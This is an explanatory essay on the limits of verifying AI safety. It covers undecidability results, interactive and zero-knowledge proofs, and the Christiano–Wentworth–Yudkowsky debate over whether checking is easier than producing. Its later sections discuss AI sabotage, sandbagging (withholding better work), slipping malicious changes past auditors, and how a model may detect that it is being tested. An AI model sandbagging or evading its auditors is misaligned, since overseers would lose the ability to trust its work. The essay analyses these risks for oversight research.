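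Proof-carrying code rejects some safe and useful programs. Gumbau Mezquita objects that an AI restricted in this way could not take a legitimate action if the proof of its safety was too long. This could be a serious limitation for a system that has to act quickly in unfamiliar situations. The method also needs a precise policy, which is much easier to write for computer memory than for harm to people. Proposals for provably safe AI face the same problem on a larger scale.

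### Systems built to halt

Another response is to build AI systems for which the halting problem does not arise. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but argue that developers should guarantee alignment by design. They would build systems from components and operations that already have proofs, and require every system to halt after a limited number of steps.

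An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), considers an ordinary neural network, which performs a fixed amount of computation and then stops. If its input has L bits, someone could in principle test all 2ᴸ inputs. In practice this is infeasible even for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, of which there are about 10²³⁶. A network that runs repeatedly as part of an agent may never stop, so Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter that forces it to. Halting makes alignment decidable in principle, as they acknowledge, but it doesn't make the system aligned or the check feasible.

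The paper also describes a less demanding method, which checks the model's outputs without examining the network. A separate program, the judge, tests each output before it takes effect and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. This works for any model that halts, however strange its reasoning, provided the judge can recognise an unacceptable output.

Gumbau Mezquita replies that the restriction to finite, halting machines does not remove the difficulty. He agrees that one fixed finite system can be checked in principle, though the check may be impossibly slow. But he argues that a general AI needs a guarantee for every finite configuration it might turn itself into, and a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 rules out an algorithm that certifies safety across all finite configurations.

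The point about slowness is sound, and Melo and colleagues had already conceded it. Pérez-Acle makes it more precise. With a limit of T steps, a checker that is always right must take roughly T steps on some programs, so in the worst case it can't do much better than running them in isolation and watching. The appeal to Trakhtenbrot's theorem is weaker, because the theorem concerns finite machines of every possible size, whereas a company knows how much memory its computers have. The theorem also doesn't apply to the judge, which tests each output as it comes and makes no prediction about the model. However, the judge would stop working if the AI could rewrite it, so self-modification remains a problem.

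### The argument from complexity

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that any fixed, sound verifier has a threshold of Kolmogorov complexity above which it can never certify some compliant cases. Hasan treats a case as a string that records an AI's input, its output and the policy it should follow, and argues that this limit does not depend on self-reference or computing time.

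According to the theorem, for all sufficiently large n, the verifier's formal system cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy, and the Kolmogorov complexity of x is greater than n". Suppose it could prove such statements for arbitrarily large n. A short program could then go through all possible proofs in order until it found a proof of such a statement for a given n, and print the x in question. Apart from n, the program has a fixed length, say 10,000 bits, and writing down n = 1,000,000 takes only a few dozen bits more. The program would thus produce x from little more than 10,000 bits, although the system had proved that this takes more than a million. The system would therefore have proved a false statement, which a sound system cannot do.

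This argument is valid and goes back to Gregory Chaitin's work in the 1970s, but it shows only that the verifier cannot prove compliance and high complexity together. Hasan's conclusion that the verifier cannot certify all compliant cases of high complexity does not follow. Suppose a hospital picks a rota at random from a vast number of acceptable ones, so the one it gets has no short description. A simple program can still check that every ward has cover on every shift. The program cannot prove that the rota has no short description, but the managers don't need to know that.

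Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output, much as in proof-carrying code. The advice is sensible but fits poorly with the claimed result. If a compliant case had no proof in the verifier's formal system, the AI would have no proof to attach. The recommendation works because many policies are easy to check in individual cases, however complex those cases are.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

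A proof about one chosen program applies only while that program stays the same. Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a rule that turns each program into a successor. He asks which programs are either both safe or both unsafe before and after the rule is applied. Using Rice's theorem, he proves that for a broad class of rules no algorithm can decide this for every program. He infers that even if a system is known to be safe now, no algorithm can tell whether it will still be safe after its next modification.

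The inference fails in his own example. A program in that example is safe if it answers every input, and the modification changes it so that it no longer answers any input except 0. This makes every safe program unsafe, so predicting that safety will be lost is always correct for programs known to be safe. The question is undecidable only because it also covers programs whose present safety is unknown.

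A weaker claim is true, though. For some kinds of self-modification, no general method can tell whether a program's successor will be safe, even when the original program has been proved safe. Suppose that each safe program stores a number n, and that its successor behaves well unless the n-th program on a list of all programs eventually halts. A method for telling which of these safe programs will have safe successors would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

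Developers can avoid such cases by restricting how a system may change. For instance, they could let it install a new version only if a proof checker that the system cannot alter accepts a proof that the new version is safe. Safety then carries over from each version to the next, within the limits of the policy and the checker. But the system has to forgo any improvement it can't prove safe, and for large neural networks that might be nearly every improvement.

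Verification is harder if an AI has to vouch for its successor's reasoning. Haider imagines an AI, Deep Thought 1.0, that acts only when it can prove the consequences will be good, and that has to design Deep Thought 2.0. Suppose both use the same formal system. To approve the new version on general grounds, the old one would have to prove that whatever this formal system proves to be good is good. Löb's theorem prevents this, because a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. The old version could vouch for a successor that used weaker axioms, but if this were repeated, the reasoning would get weaker with every generation. The theorem does not rule out a proof of something more specific, such as that Deep Thought 2.0 has no instruction for opening the safe.

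Without proofs, developers would have to rely on a classifier that estimates whether each proposed change is safe. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) finds a limit on this approach when safe and unsafe changes look partly alike to the classifier. If the risk per change falls according to a power law, fast enough to keep the total risk bounded over an unlimited series of changes, then the sum of the classifier's acceptance rates for useful changes is also bounded, so improvement would all but stop. For a system that keeps rewriting itself, this is a more serious obstacle than the lack of a universal test, because it applies to the approximate checking that people would otherwise use.

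### Supervision by another AI

Gumbau Mezquita argues that handing the whole task to a second AI brings back the regress of verifiers in a stricter form. A supervisor weaker than the system it audits sees only part of that system's behaviour and will miss some violations. A supervisor strong enough to audit a general AI must be a general AI too, so it is subject to the same limits, as is any supervisor placed above it. He applies this dilemma to debate and other proposals for using AI to oversee AI.

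Both halves of the dilemma depend on how he models supervision. His weak supervisor sees only a system's outputs on a finite set of inputs. It can't read the code, as a person can with the ten-line program, or request a proof. His strong supervisor rewrites itself, but a supervisor doesn't need to. A proof checker, for example, is a fixed program that can be far simpler than the system whose proofs it checks. The dilemma is a good reason not to trust a supervisor that only samples another system's behaviour, but it doesn't cover a weak verifier that can request evidence and question the prover about it.

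## How a weak verifier can check a much stronger prover

A written certificate helps only if the verifier has time to read it, and many true claims have no known certificate that is short enough. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff proposed a different kind of proof in their 1985 paper *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*. The recipient of such a proof "must actively ask questions" and accepts a small chance of error. László Babai independently devised a similar scheme, with a prover called Merlin and a verifier called Arthur. In *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*, Babai describes Merlin as "infinitely intelligent but never trusted", and a cautious user might want to treat a superhuman AI the same way.

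Both schemes put no limit on the prover's computing power, while the verifier has to finish in polynomial time. In the journal version of their paper, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) point out that the verifier needs to trust only the randomness of its own coin tosses, so it doesn't have to trust the prover or know what program the prover runs.

### What questioning adds to a certificate

Suppose an engineer has plans of two computer networks with 50 machines each and wants to know whether they have the same layout. They do if some renaming of the machines turns one plan into the other, and that renaming is a certificate that they match. If the layouts differ, there are 50!, or about 3 × 10⁶⁴, renamings to rule out. In *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1991) gave an interactive proof that two layouts differ, when nobody knew of a short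 certificate for this.

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two plans, shuffles the names of its machines at random and sends the result to the prover.
2. The prover replies with the plan it thinks the verifier picked.
3. The verifier rejects if the reply is wrong. Otherwise it starts again with fresh coin tosses.

If the layouts differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell which plan a shuffled copy came from. If they are the same, shuffled copies of the two plans look alike, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess. Its chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. The prover sends 20 bits in all, and they don't reveal where the layouts differ.

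The coin tosses are essential. If the prover could predict every question, it could write out the whole conversation beforehand as an ordinary certificate, so questioning would not let the verifier check anything beyond NP. Most researchers also suspect that coin tosses without questions would add little. In the network example, the prover must not see the coin, but Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed how to convert any interactive proof into one with public coin tosses, provided that the prover sees each toss only after committing to its previous answer.

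### The sum-check protocol

Around 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan designed a protocol of this public kind, and many of the later results build on it. The prover claims to know what a polynomial's values add up to over all combinations of zeros and ones. The verifier tests the claim without doing the addition. The lecture notes MIT's *SumCheck* (2026) set out the general procedure, and a small case shows how it works. Take the polynomial

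g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁

and suppose the prover claims that its values at the eight inputs made of zeros and ones add up to 8. Both parties calculate modulo 101, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. Nothing gets lost here, because no value of g at these inputs exceeds 3, so the true sum is at most 24.

1. The prover leaves x₁ open, adds up g over the four combinations of x₂ and x₃, and sends the result, 6X + 1. At X = 0 and X = 1 this gives 1 and 7. The verifier checks that 1 + 7 = 8, as claimed. It then sends a random number between 0 and 100 as a challenge, say 5. Since 6 × 5 + 1 = 31, the prover now has to show that the values of g with x₁ = 5 add up to 31.
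2. The prover sets x₁ = 5, leaves x₂ open, adds up over x₃ and sends 11X + 10. The verifier checks that 10 + 21 = 31 and sends the challenge 7. The new target is 11 × 7 + 10 = 87.
3. The prover sets x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 7 and sends 7X + 40. The verifier checks that 40 + 47 = 87 and picks the challenge 3, which gives 61.
4. The verifier computes g(5, 7, 3) = 35 + 21 + 5 = 61 for itself. The two numbers agree, so it accepts.

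Now suppose the prover claims the sum is 9. It can't send 6X + 1, because 1 + 7 is not 9, so it has to send another line, such as 7X + 1. Since 101 is prime, two different lines modulo 101 meet in at most one point, so the false line gives a wrong value for at least 100 of the 101 possible challenges. When that happens, the prover has another false claim to defend and must send another false line. The table shows the resulting exchange if the challenges are again 5, 7 and 3.

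| Round | True line | Line sent | Challenge | True value | Value of line sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6X + 1 | 7X + 1 | 5 | 31 | 36 |
| 2 | 11X + 10 | 16X + 10 | 7 | 87 | 21 |
| 3 | 7X + 40 | 42X + 40 | 3 | 61 | 65 |

Each false line passes the check for its round. In round 2, for example, 10 + 26 = 36. But the prover ends up claiming that g(5, 7, 3) is 65, and the verifier rejects this because it computes 61.

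The prover can escape detection only if a challenge falls where its false line crosses the true one. The chance of this is at most 1/101 in each round, so a false claim survives all three rounds with probability at most 3/101, or about 3 per cent. Greater intelligence doesn't help the prover, because it has to commit to each line before it sees the challenge.

A large enough prime makes the error as small as one likes. With 2¹²⁷ − 1, which has 39 digits, the bound on the error falls below one in 10³⁷. In general, if the polynomial has m variables, none raised to a power above d, and the prime is p, the bound is md/p.

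With three variables, the verifier could just add up the eight values itself. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ values, but the protocol needs only 100 short rounds and one evaluation of g.

### From sums to IP = PSPACE

A translation called arithmetization turns many questions into questions about the sum of a polynomial. It uses 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. Suppose a ward needs nurse Ana or nurse Ben on Monday night, but not both. If a stands for "Ana works" and b for "Ben works", the rule becomes (a + b − ab)(1 − ab), which is 1 for an acceptable choice and 0 for any other. Its values for the four possible inputs add up to 2, the number of acceptable choices.

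A hospital with 30 nurses and 90 shifts has 2,700 yes-or-no choices to make, one for each pairing of nurse and shift. Suppose its AI reports that no rota can satisfy all the rules. Claims that no solution exists have, in general, no known short certificate. But this claim is equivalent to a certain sum being zero, so the managers' computer could confirm it in 2,700 rounds of the sum-check protocol, using a prime larger than 2²⁷⁰⁰. The managers would then know that they have to relax a rule, but not which rules conflict.

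Adi Shamir extended the method to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is deciding whether a player can force a win in a game of limited length. In chess, White has a forced win if there is a move for White such that, for every reply by Black, there is a further move for White, and so on to checkmate. When such a statement is translated into a polynomial, "for every" becomes a product over the two values of a variable, and "there is" becomes a long "or". Each of these steps can double the powers in the polynomial, which would soon make it too long to send, so Shamir found a way to keep the powers small.

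If Black always has three legal replies, a forced mate in 60 moves involves 3⁵⁹ lines of play, or about 10²⁸. No computer could check them all. But a laptop could, in principle, verify the win with near certainty by sending questions to a prover that had found it and checking the answers.

IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory. Shamir's theorem states that IP = PSPACE. The easier half to prove is that every problem in IP is also in PSPACE. A computer with polynomial memory can search all possible conversations and find the prover's best replies, so a more powerful prover couldn't convince the verifier of anything more.

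According to the IEEE Computer Society's citation for the two papers behind it, the result was a surprise because earlier work had suggested that even the negative counterparts of NP problems were unlikely to have interactive proofs. That earlier work concerned computations that consult an oracle, and Shamir's theorem fails for some of these. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) regard this as an obstacle to using the theorem when the oracle stands for human judgment.

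### Conviction without insight

In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier becomes convinced that a claim is true and learns nothing else. The best-known example, from the same paper by Goldreich and colleagues, involves colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour. Finding such a colouring can be very hard. A prover who showed the colouring would give the solution away, so the two parties do the following instead.

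1. The prover swaps the three colours around at random, so that, for instance, every red point becomes green. It then puts the colour of each point in a separate locked box and hands over all the boxes.
2. The verifier picks one link at random.
3. The prover unlocks the two boxes at the ends of that link. The verifier rejects if the colours are the same.

They repeat this many times, each time with a new random swap and new boxes. If the network has 100 links and no valid colouring, at least one link must join two boxes that contain the same colour or something that isn't a colour, and the verifier picks such a link with probability at least 1/100. The MIT lecture notes *Self-Proving LLMs* (Gozon and Tian, 2026) suggest as many rounds as the square of the number of links, which is 10,000 here. A false claim survives that many rounds with probability below one in 10⁴³.

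The verifier sees only pairs of different colours, and the random swaps prevent it from combining what it sees in different rounds. Goldreich and colleagues make this precise with a simulator, a program that produces a fake record of the conversation without knowing any colouring. The simulator guesses which link the verifier will pick and puts two different random colours in the boxes at its ends. If the guess is wrong, it discards the attempt and tries again. No fast test can tell the fake records from real ones, so whatever the verifier can work out from a real conversation, it could have worked out alone.

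In practice, encryption replaces the boxes. The secrecy then depends on the encryption being hard to break, but the soundness does not. In the scheme that Goldreich and colleagues use, no encrypted message can decrypt to two different colours, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can't change a colour after the verifier has picked a link.

Three-colouring is NP-complete, which means that we can translate every problem in NP into it, including whether a theorem has a formal proof of at most a million lines. An AI company could therefore convince mathematicians that its model had proved a famous conjecture without showing them any of the proof. Gozon and Tian give more everyday uses, such as an auctioneer proving which bid was highest while keeping all the bids secret.

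Zero-knowledge proofs show that a verifier can be justifiably almost certain that a claim is true without learning any of the prover's reasoning.

### Reading a few bits of a long proof

The PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem, from the early 1990s, concerns written proofs. It establishes that any NP certificate can be rewritten in a somewhat longer format that a verifier can test by reading a fixed number of bits at random places, however long the certificate is. A correct certificate always passes, while any attempt to prove a false claim fails with probability at least 1/2, and a few dozen repetitions make the chance of error tiny.

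The new format spreads every mistake across the whole text. In an ordinary proof, anyone who reads only a sample can miss one wrong line among 17 million. A proof in the new format includes the values of suitable polynomials at a great many points. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree at most points, just as the false lines in the sum-check protocol were wrong for almost every challenge.

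The PCP theorem requires the proof to be fixed before the verifier chooses where to look. In *Lecture 26*, Apon contrasts this with IP = PSPACE, where the prover can adapt its answers to the questions. In 1992 Joe Kilian found a way to hold the prover to a fixed proof without sending the whole proof. The prover first sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the proof, then reveals only the bits the verifier asks for, along with evidence that they match the fingerprint. Chen and colleagues note that descendants of this method are already in wide use.

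These short proofs are sound only against provers who can't break the cryptography. A prover who could find two texts with the same fingerprint could switch between them and prove false statements. Complexity theorists therefore call them arguments rather than proofs. The sum-check protocol makes no such assumption about the prover. Someone who fears that an AI might discover new attacks on cryptography has a reason to prefer proofs, even where they are slower.

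### Questioning two provers

A verifier can check even harder claims by questioning two provers who can't communicate, much as detectives question suspects in separate rooms. *MIP\* = RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example. Two provers claim there is a way to split the machines of a network into two groups, A and B, so that at least 90 per cent of the cables run between the groups. The verifier knows that every machine has the same number of cables, and that the best possible split puts either at least 90 per cent or at most 60 per cent of the cables between the groups.

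The verifier picks a random cable and sends each prover the name of a machine at one of its two ends, choosing the end separately for each prover. Each prover replies "A" or "B". Their replies must match if they received the same machine and differ otherwise. Provers who have a good split pass at least 95 per cent of the time. If no good split exists, no strategy passes more than 90 per cent of the time, so a few thousand rounds clearly distinguish the two cases.

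The test works because neither prover knows which machine the other received. To give matching replies about the same machine, both must follow nearly the same split, and a bad split fails when the verifier asks about the two ends of a cable. The verifier looks at only one cable per round, so its work grows with the logarithm of the network's size, and it could test a claim about a network far too large to read.

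Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that two or more separated provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier of exactly the claims in NEXP, the class of problems whose certificates may be exponentially long. This theorem is called MIP = NEXP. NEXP is provably larger than NP, so questioning separated provers certainly lets the verifier check more than short certificates would. Two copies of the same AI model could serve as the provers, since the theorem allows them to agree on a strategy beforehand. The guarantee disappears if they can exchange messages during the questioning, so someone would have to prevent that.

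Ji and colleagues studied a verifier with an ordinary computer and provers that share quantum entanglement, a link between particles that correlates measurement results but can't carry messages. They showed how to turn any program into a two-prover game. If the program halts, the provers have a strategy that always wins. If it runs forever, no strategy wins with probability greater than 1/2.

The game is built by repeated compression. A game that the provers can win if a given program halts within n steps is easy to design. The compression procedure turns it into a game of similar size that covers 2ⁿ steps. It does this by making the provers generate their own questions and using properties of entanglement to test whether they do so honestly. A final construction has the same effect as compressing without end, so it covers any number of steps. The provers can thus convince the verifier of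 any correct "yes" answer to a problem in RE, the class of problems whose "yes" answers some program can confirm in a finite time, however long.

The theorem doesn't contradict Turing's proof that no algorithm solves the halting problem, because the verifier can't decide anything without the provers' help. The verifier's running time depends on the program's length, not on how long the program runs. Pérez-Acle's program, for example, opens a safe if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. If it would open the safe after 10¹⁰⁰ steps, two entangled provers could convince a laptop of this. But they can't convince it that the safe will stay closed forever, even if this is true, and that is what someone worried about safety would want to know.

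Which of the two claims is provable depends on how one models entanglement. Ji and colleagues treat the provers' particles as two separate systems. Lin (2025), in *MIP^co = coRE*, uses a more general model, in which the provers measure a single system and the order of their measurements makes no difference. This reverses the result, so the provers can convince the verifier that a program runs forever but not, in general, that it halts. A game could in theory reveal which model fits nature, but Lin reports that its question and answer sets have around 10²⁰ members. Nobody is close to using either theorem in practice. *Two prover perfect zero knowledge for MIP\** (2024) adds that, in the model of Ji and colleagues, two provers can prove in zero knowledge that a program halts.

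### Provers with limited computing power

Unlike Merlin, a real AI can do only a limited amount of work. In Shamir's protocol, the prover may need at least 2 to the power S log S steps to prove the result of a computation that uses S bits of memory. For just 100 bits, that is about 10²⁰⁰ steps. The hospital's AI would have a similar problem. Even if it had found a quick argument that the rules conflict, the obvious way to do its part in the rota proof is to add up 2²⁷⁰⁰ terms.

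In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum introduced doubly-efficient proofs, in which proving takes only moderately more work than computing the answer, and verifying takes far less. Their protocol applies to computations expressed as a circuit, in which each layer of simple operations uses the results of the layer before.

1. The prover runs the computation and sends the output.
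2. The two parties use the sum-check protocol to reduce the claim about the output to a claim about one number, which depends on the results of the layer before.
3. They do the same for that layer and so on, until the remaining claim is about the input.
4. The verifier has the input, so it checks this last claim itself.

According to MIT, the verifier's time grows in proportion to the length of the input and the number of layers, but only slightly with the total number of operations. The prover's time is polynomial in that total. The protocol therefore suits computations with many operations but few layers.

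Many neural networks have this shape, so a protocol of this kind could help the hospital check whether an outside company is secretly running a cheaper model than the one it sells. If the company commits to the model's weights in advance, a proof can show that the output came from that model.

*On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2017) gives an example in which the prover makes a negative claim. Suppose a social network has 1,000 members, and the prover claims that no four of them are all friends with one another. If such a group existed, its four names would be a certificate. The obvious way to confirm that none exists is to check about 41 billion groups of four. In the interactive proof, the prover does work of roughly that order, while the verifier's work is nearly proportional to the length of the list of friendships, which has at most 499,500 entries.

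Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum later found doubly-efficient proofs for computations that take polynomial time and little memory, even if they have many layers. Goldreich explains that the method only covers problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, because the honest prover itself runs in polynomial time. The verifier saves work, but with more time it could have found the answer alone. A dishonest prover with unlimited computing power still can't get a false claim accepted, except with negligible probability.

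### What the guarantees require

Gozon and Tian draw perhaps the most optimistic conclusion from these theorems. They write, "very informally", that essentially any problem one could dream of solving is in PSPACE, so people should be able to verify language models' answers, and the models therefore "shouldn't hallucinate". They also stress that soundness applies to each answer separately. A model that scores 99 per cent on a medical benchmark may still be wrong about a particular patient, but a sound verifier would be unlikely to accept a wrong answer about any patient.

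This holds only if the claim has a formal specification. Gozon and Tian give the example of someone who asks a model what to say to a professor. No polynomial represents the right answer to that question, and turning ordinary language into precise statements is a separate problem.

The verifier's random choices must also be unpredictable to the prover. If the prover in the sum-check example knew that the first challenge would be 5, it could claim a sum of 9 and send 62X + 24. At X = 0 and X = 1 this gives 24 and 86, which add to 110, or 9 modulo 101. At X = 5 it gives 31, the true value, so the prover could answer honestly from then on and the verifier would accept a false claim.

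This matters in practice because many systems save time by doing without a live verifier. In the Fiat–Shamir transform, the prover computes each challenge itself by running the messages so far through a hash function, which scrambles data in a fixed way. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) notes that the protocols already known to be unsound under this transform were all contrived to fail, and presents an attack on a standard protocol. A verifier who generates fresh random numbers during the conversation doesn't face this danger.

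The prover has to be able and willing to do the extra work. Completeness guarantees that a convincing strategy exists for every true claim, but Gozon and Tian point out that it doesn't provide a way to compute that strategy. A model trained to give correct answers won't automatically be able to prove them, and the proofs behind IP = PSPACE consist of polynomial coefficients, which are nothing like the text that language models learn from. Some researchers, including Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, therefore train models to act as provers and verifiers. A failed proof doesn't show that a claim is false, because the prover may lack the skill to defend it.

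Where these conditions hold, the theorems show that a verifier doesn't have to match the prover's ability or follow its reasoning. Yampolskiy's warning about oracles depends on the assumption that it must. The theorems also contradict Gumbau Mezquita's claim that a weak supervisor is bound to miss violations, at least for precisely defined violations. In the sum-check protocol, the verifier only needs to be able to check a few additions and evaluate g once.

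The theorems don't contradict Yampolskiy's claim that some decisions have no explanation people could understand. Someone who accepts an interactive proof may have no idea why the statement it proves is true, and a zero-knowledge proof guarantees that they learn nothing about why. The theorems also don't supply the specification, which people still have to get right.

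## The argument that checking is not always easier than producing

The protocols in which a weak verifier questions a strong prover all begin with a precisely stated claim. Some researchers accept the theorems about these protocols but doubt that many of the questions people will ask a superhuman AI can be stated that precisely. Several of them work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and want to know whether AI could safely do some of that work itself.

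### Problems with easy checks by definition

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects to the rule of thumb, which people often take from thinking about P versus NP, that checking is easier than producing. He points out that NP contains, by definition, the problems whose answers are easy to check, so the rule only means that checking is easier than producing when checking is easy. It doesn't show how many of the problems people care about have answers that are easy to check.

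Wentworth uses the halting problem as a counterexample to the claim that checking is always easier than producing. Anyone can easily write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and stops, but no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

Producing and checking are not quite comparable in this example, because the producer can pick an easy case while the checker has to deal with all of them. In reply to Wentworth, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the example of making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A 12-inch pile clearly meets the requirement. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require precise instruments and a philosophical discussion of what "tall" means, but a customer who receives such a pile can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who can't tell whether a program halts can ask for one that obviously does. Proof-carrying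 code relies on the same policy.

The checker can also ask the producer for evidence that makes an answer easier to check. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recognise such a product without knowing the primes. Checking is harder than producing here only if the producer keeps the primes secret, because a checker who has them can quickly confirm that they are prime and multiply them.

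Vanessa Kosoy replied more formally that, for a fixed type of yes-or-no question, checking never has to take more work than producing if any sound method of proof is allowed. The checker can ignore the producer's proof and rerun the producer's method. This is correct, but it is little help with a superhuman AI, because the checker would need a copy of the AI's method and as much computing power as the AI.

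### When the producer wants the check to fail

Asking again works well when the producer is cooperative. Wentworth worries about a producer who looks for cases that will fool the checker, such as a program that seems certain to halt but doesn't. He thinks checking becomes hard when someone is trying to defeat the check or when it has to cover every possible input.

Christiano pointed out that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. Wentworth replied that this is only because nobody expects reviewers or investigators to catch everything, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review papers if the penalty for missing an error were death. Christiano answered that under the same penalty nobody would feel competent to write papers either, and that people can delegate work as long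 as they have a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

A small chance of catching a cheat is more useful when the cheat has to succeed many times. If an accountant falsifies the books every week and auditors have a 5 per cent chance of noticing each time, they have a 92 per cent chance of catching him within 50 weeks. An AI that only needs to get one malicious change past the same auditors will succeed 95 per cent of the time.

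In computer security, an attacker can hide a hole anywhere in a program, so a defender has to look everywhere. But once someone points out a hole, it is usually easy to confirm, if necessary by carrying out the attack. Christiano expects AI systems to point out many of these holes, and asked for an example of one that is hard to confirm even after it has been pointed out. Wentworth replied that a lack of known examples is very weak evidence against such holes, since people would mostly fail to notice them. Christiano answered that he had looked at results from a contest for C programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them. He suggested looking for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to recognise, in fields where the truth eventually comes out.

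Confirming every security hole an AI reports doesn't show that there are no others. An attack proves that a hole exists, but there is generally no known short proof that a program has none. An interactive proof could show this in some cases, but only after someone has specified what counts as a hole. Without one, how much an unsuccessful search should reassure people depends on how skilled and trustworthy the searcher is.

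### Yudkowsky and Christiano on superhuman plans

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that people could not check the plans that matter most. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he says that someone will have to use a powerful AI for a "pivotal act" that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. If people can't already carry out such an act, the AI's plan must rely on facts about the world that they don't know, so they can't use their own knowledge to predict what the plan will do. He adds that an AI whose plans people fully understand in advance must be much weaker than they are in that field.

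This last claim is false for chess, where people can confirm a forced checkmate that a far stronger program has found. But the rules of chess are fully known, and Yudkowsky is thinking of fields like biology and human psychology. He compares a superhuman plan to an air conditioner design sent back to the thirteenth century. People then would not understand why the air comes out cold, even with a correct design in front of them.

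They could, however, build the machine and feel the cold air. Such a trial shows that a device does what its users want, but it may not reveal side effects. Refrigerators used chlorofluorocarbons for over forty years before chemists realised that these gases could damage the ozone layer. Some plans don't allow a trial at all. Yudkowsky thinks people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He fears that without the textbook they will make mistakes, and that the first serious one will kill everybody.

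In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano replied that Yudkowsky's claim about checking is "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". In his experience of research and development, checking is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". When a reader asked for examples, he said that a mediocre computer scientist can recognise important new ideas without being able to come up with them. He added that confirming that general relativity explains known phenomena is much easier than inventing it, and that one can test a graphics processor by running computations on it. He thinks the same is true of philosophy and ideas about alignment, though he admits the evidence there is less objective.

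The processor is the most convincing of these examples, but ordinary tests would not expose a circuit that misbehaves only after a secret signal. The history of science also shows that recognising good ideas can take a long time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed in an aether that carried light waves, despite a lack of evidence. They gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. In mathematics, Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake, although other mathematicians could then confirm the mistake easily, as Christiano would expect.

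Wentworth adds that people who lack expertise often don't know what to ask. A customer can see that a program works, but may not think to ask whether another programmer will be able to modify it later.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree partly about what people would have to check. Yudkowsky imagines a single decisive plan. Christiano thinks no one act has to be decisive, and that AI systems will speed up alignment research well before they become catastrophically dangerous. People can try out many small contributions one at a time. But Christiano grants that people usually solve technical problems by failing and trying again, and that they may not be forced to solve alignment until it is too late. This weakens his appeal to experience, because much of the success in most fields of research and development has come from repeated attempts.

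Checking can also be much easier than producing and still be too much work for people. If checking takes one per cent as much work as producing, and AI systems do a million researcher-years of work in a year, people would need 10,000 researcher-years to check it all.

### Innocent mistakes, sabotage and withheld work

A check that catches honest mistakes may fail against deliberate deception. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process that produced it. Most real evaluations do both. For example, a detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and Bob probably couldn't make up such a good story. A superintelligent Bob could, so the same story would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a manager may be able to catch an employee's accidental bugs but not bugs hidden on purpose.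 The manager's review is still good enough if the manager has strong reasons to trust the employee.

Carlsmith notes that physics and biology have not generally had to withstand much active sabotage. Christiano's examples are therefore better evidence that people can check an AI's work when the AI makes honest mistakes than when it is trying to deceive them.

But Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval can cause an AI's errors to escape notice even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Suppose an AI makes ten kinds of mistake, and reviewers notice nine of them. Training will tend to remove those nine and leave the tenth. The work improves, but the reviewers catch almost none of the remaining errors. An AI may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, it might save a test for hidden misbehaviour in a file called "scheming_test.py", which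 could reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.

People also want an AI's best work, and they can't ensure they get it by rejecting bad work. An AI that covertly pursues its own aims could produce correct but second-rate research and keep its better ideas to itself, which researchers call sandbagging. The soundness of an interactive proof doesn't protect against this, because the verifier tests only the claims the prover chooses to make. For some optimisation problems, a certificate can prove that no better solution exists, but nobody knows how to write one for a research paper.

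### Verifier's law

How easily people can check a task may also affect how well AI learns to do it. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), proposes that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Verifiable tasks, in his sense, have five properties:

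- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- A check takes a few seconds.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
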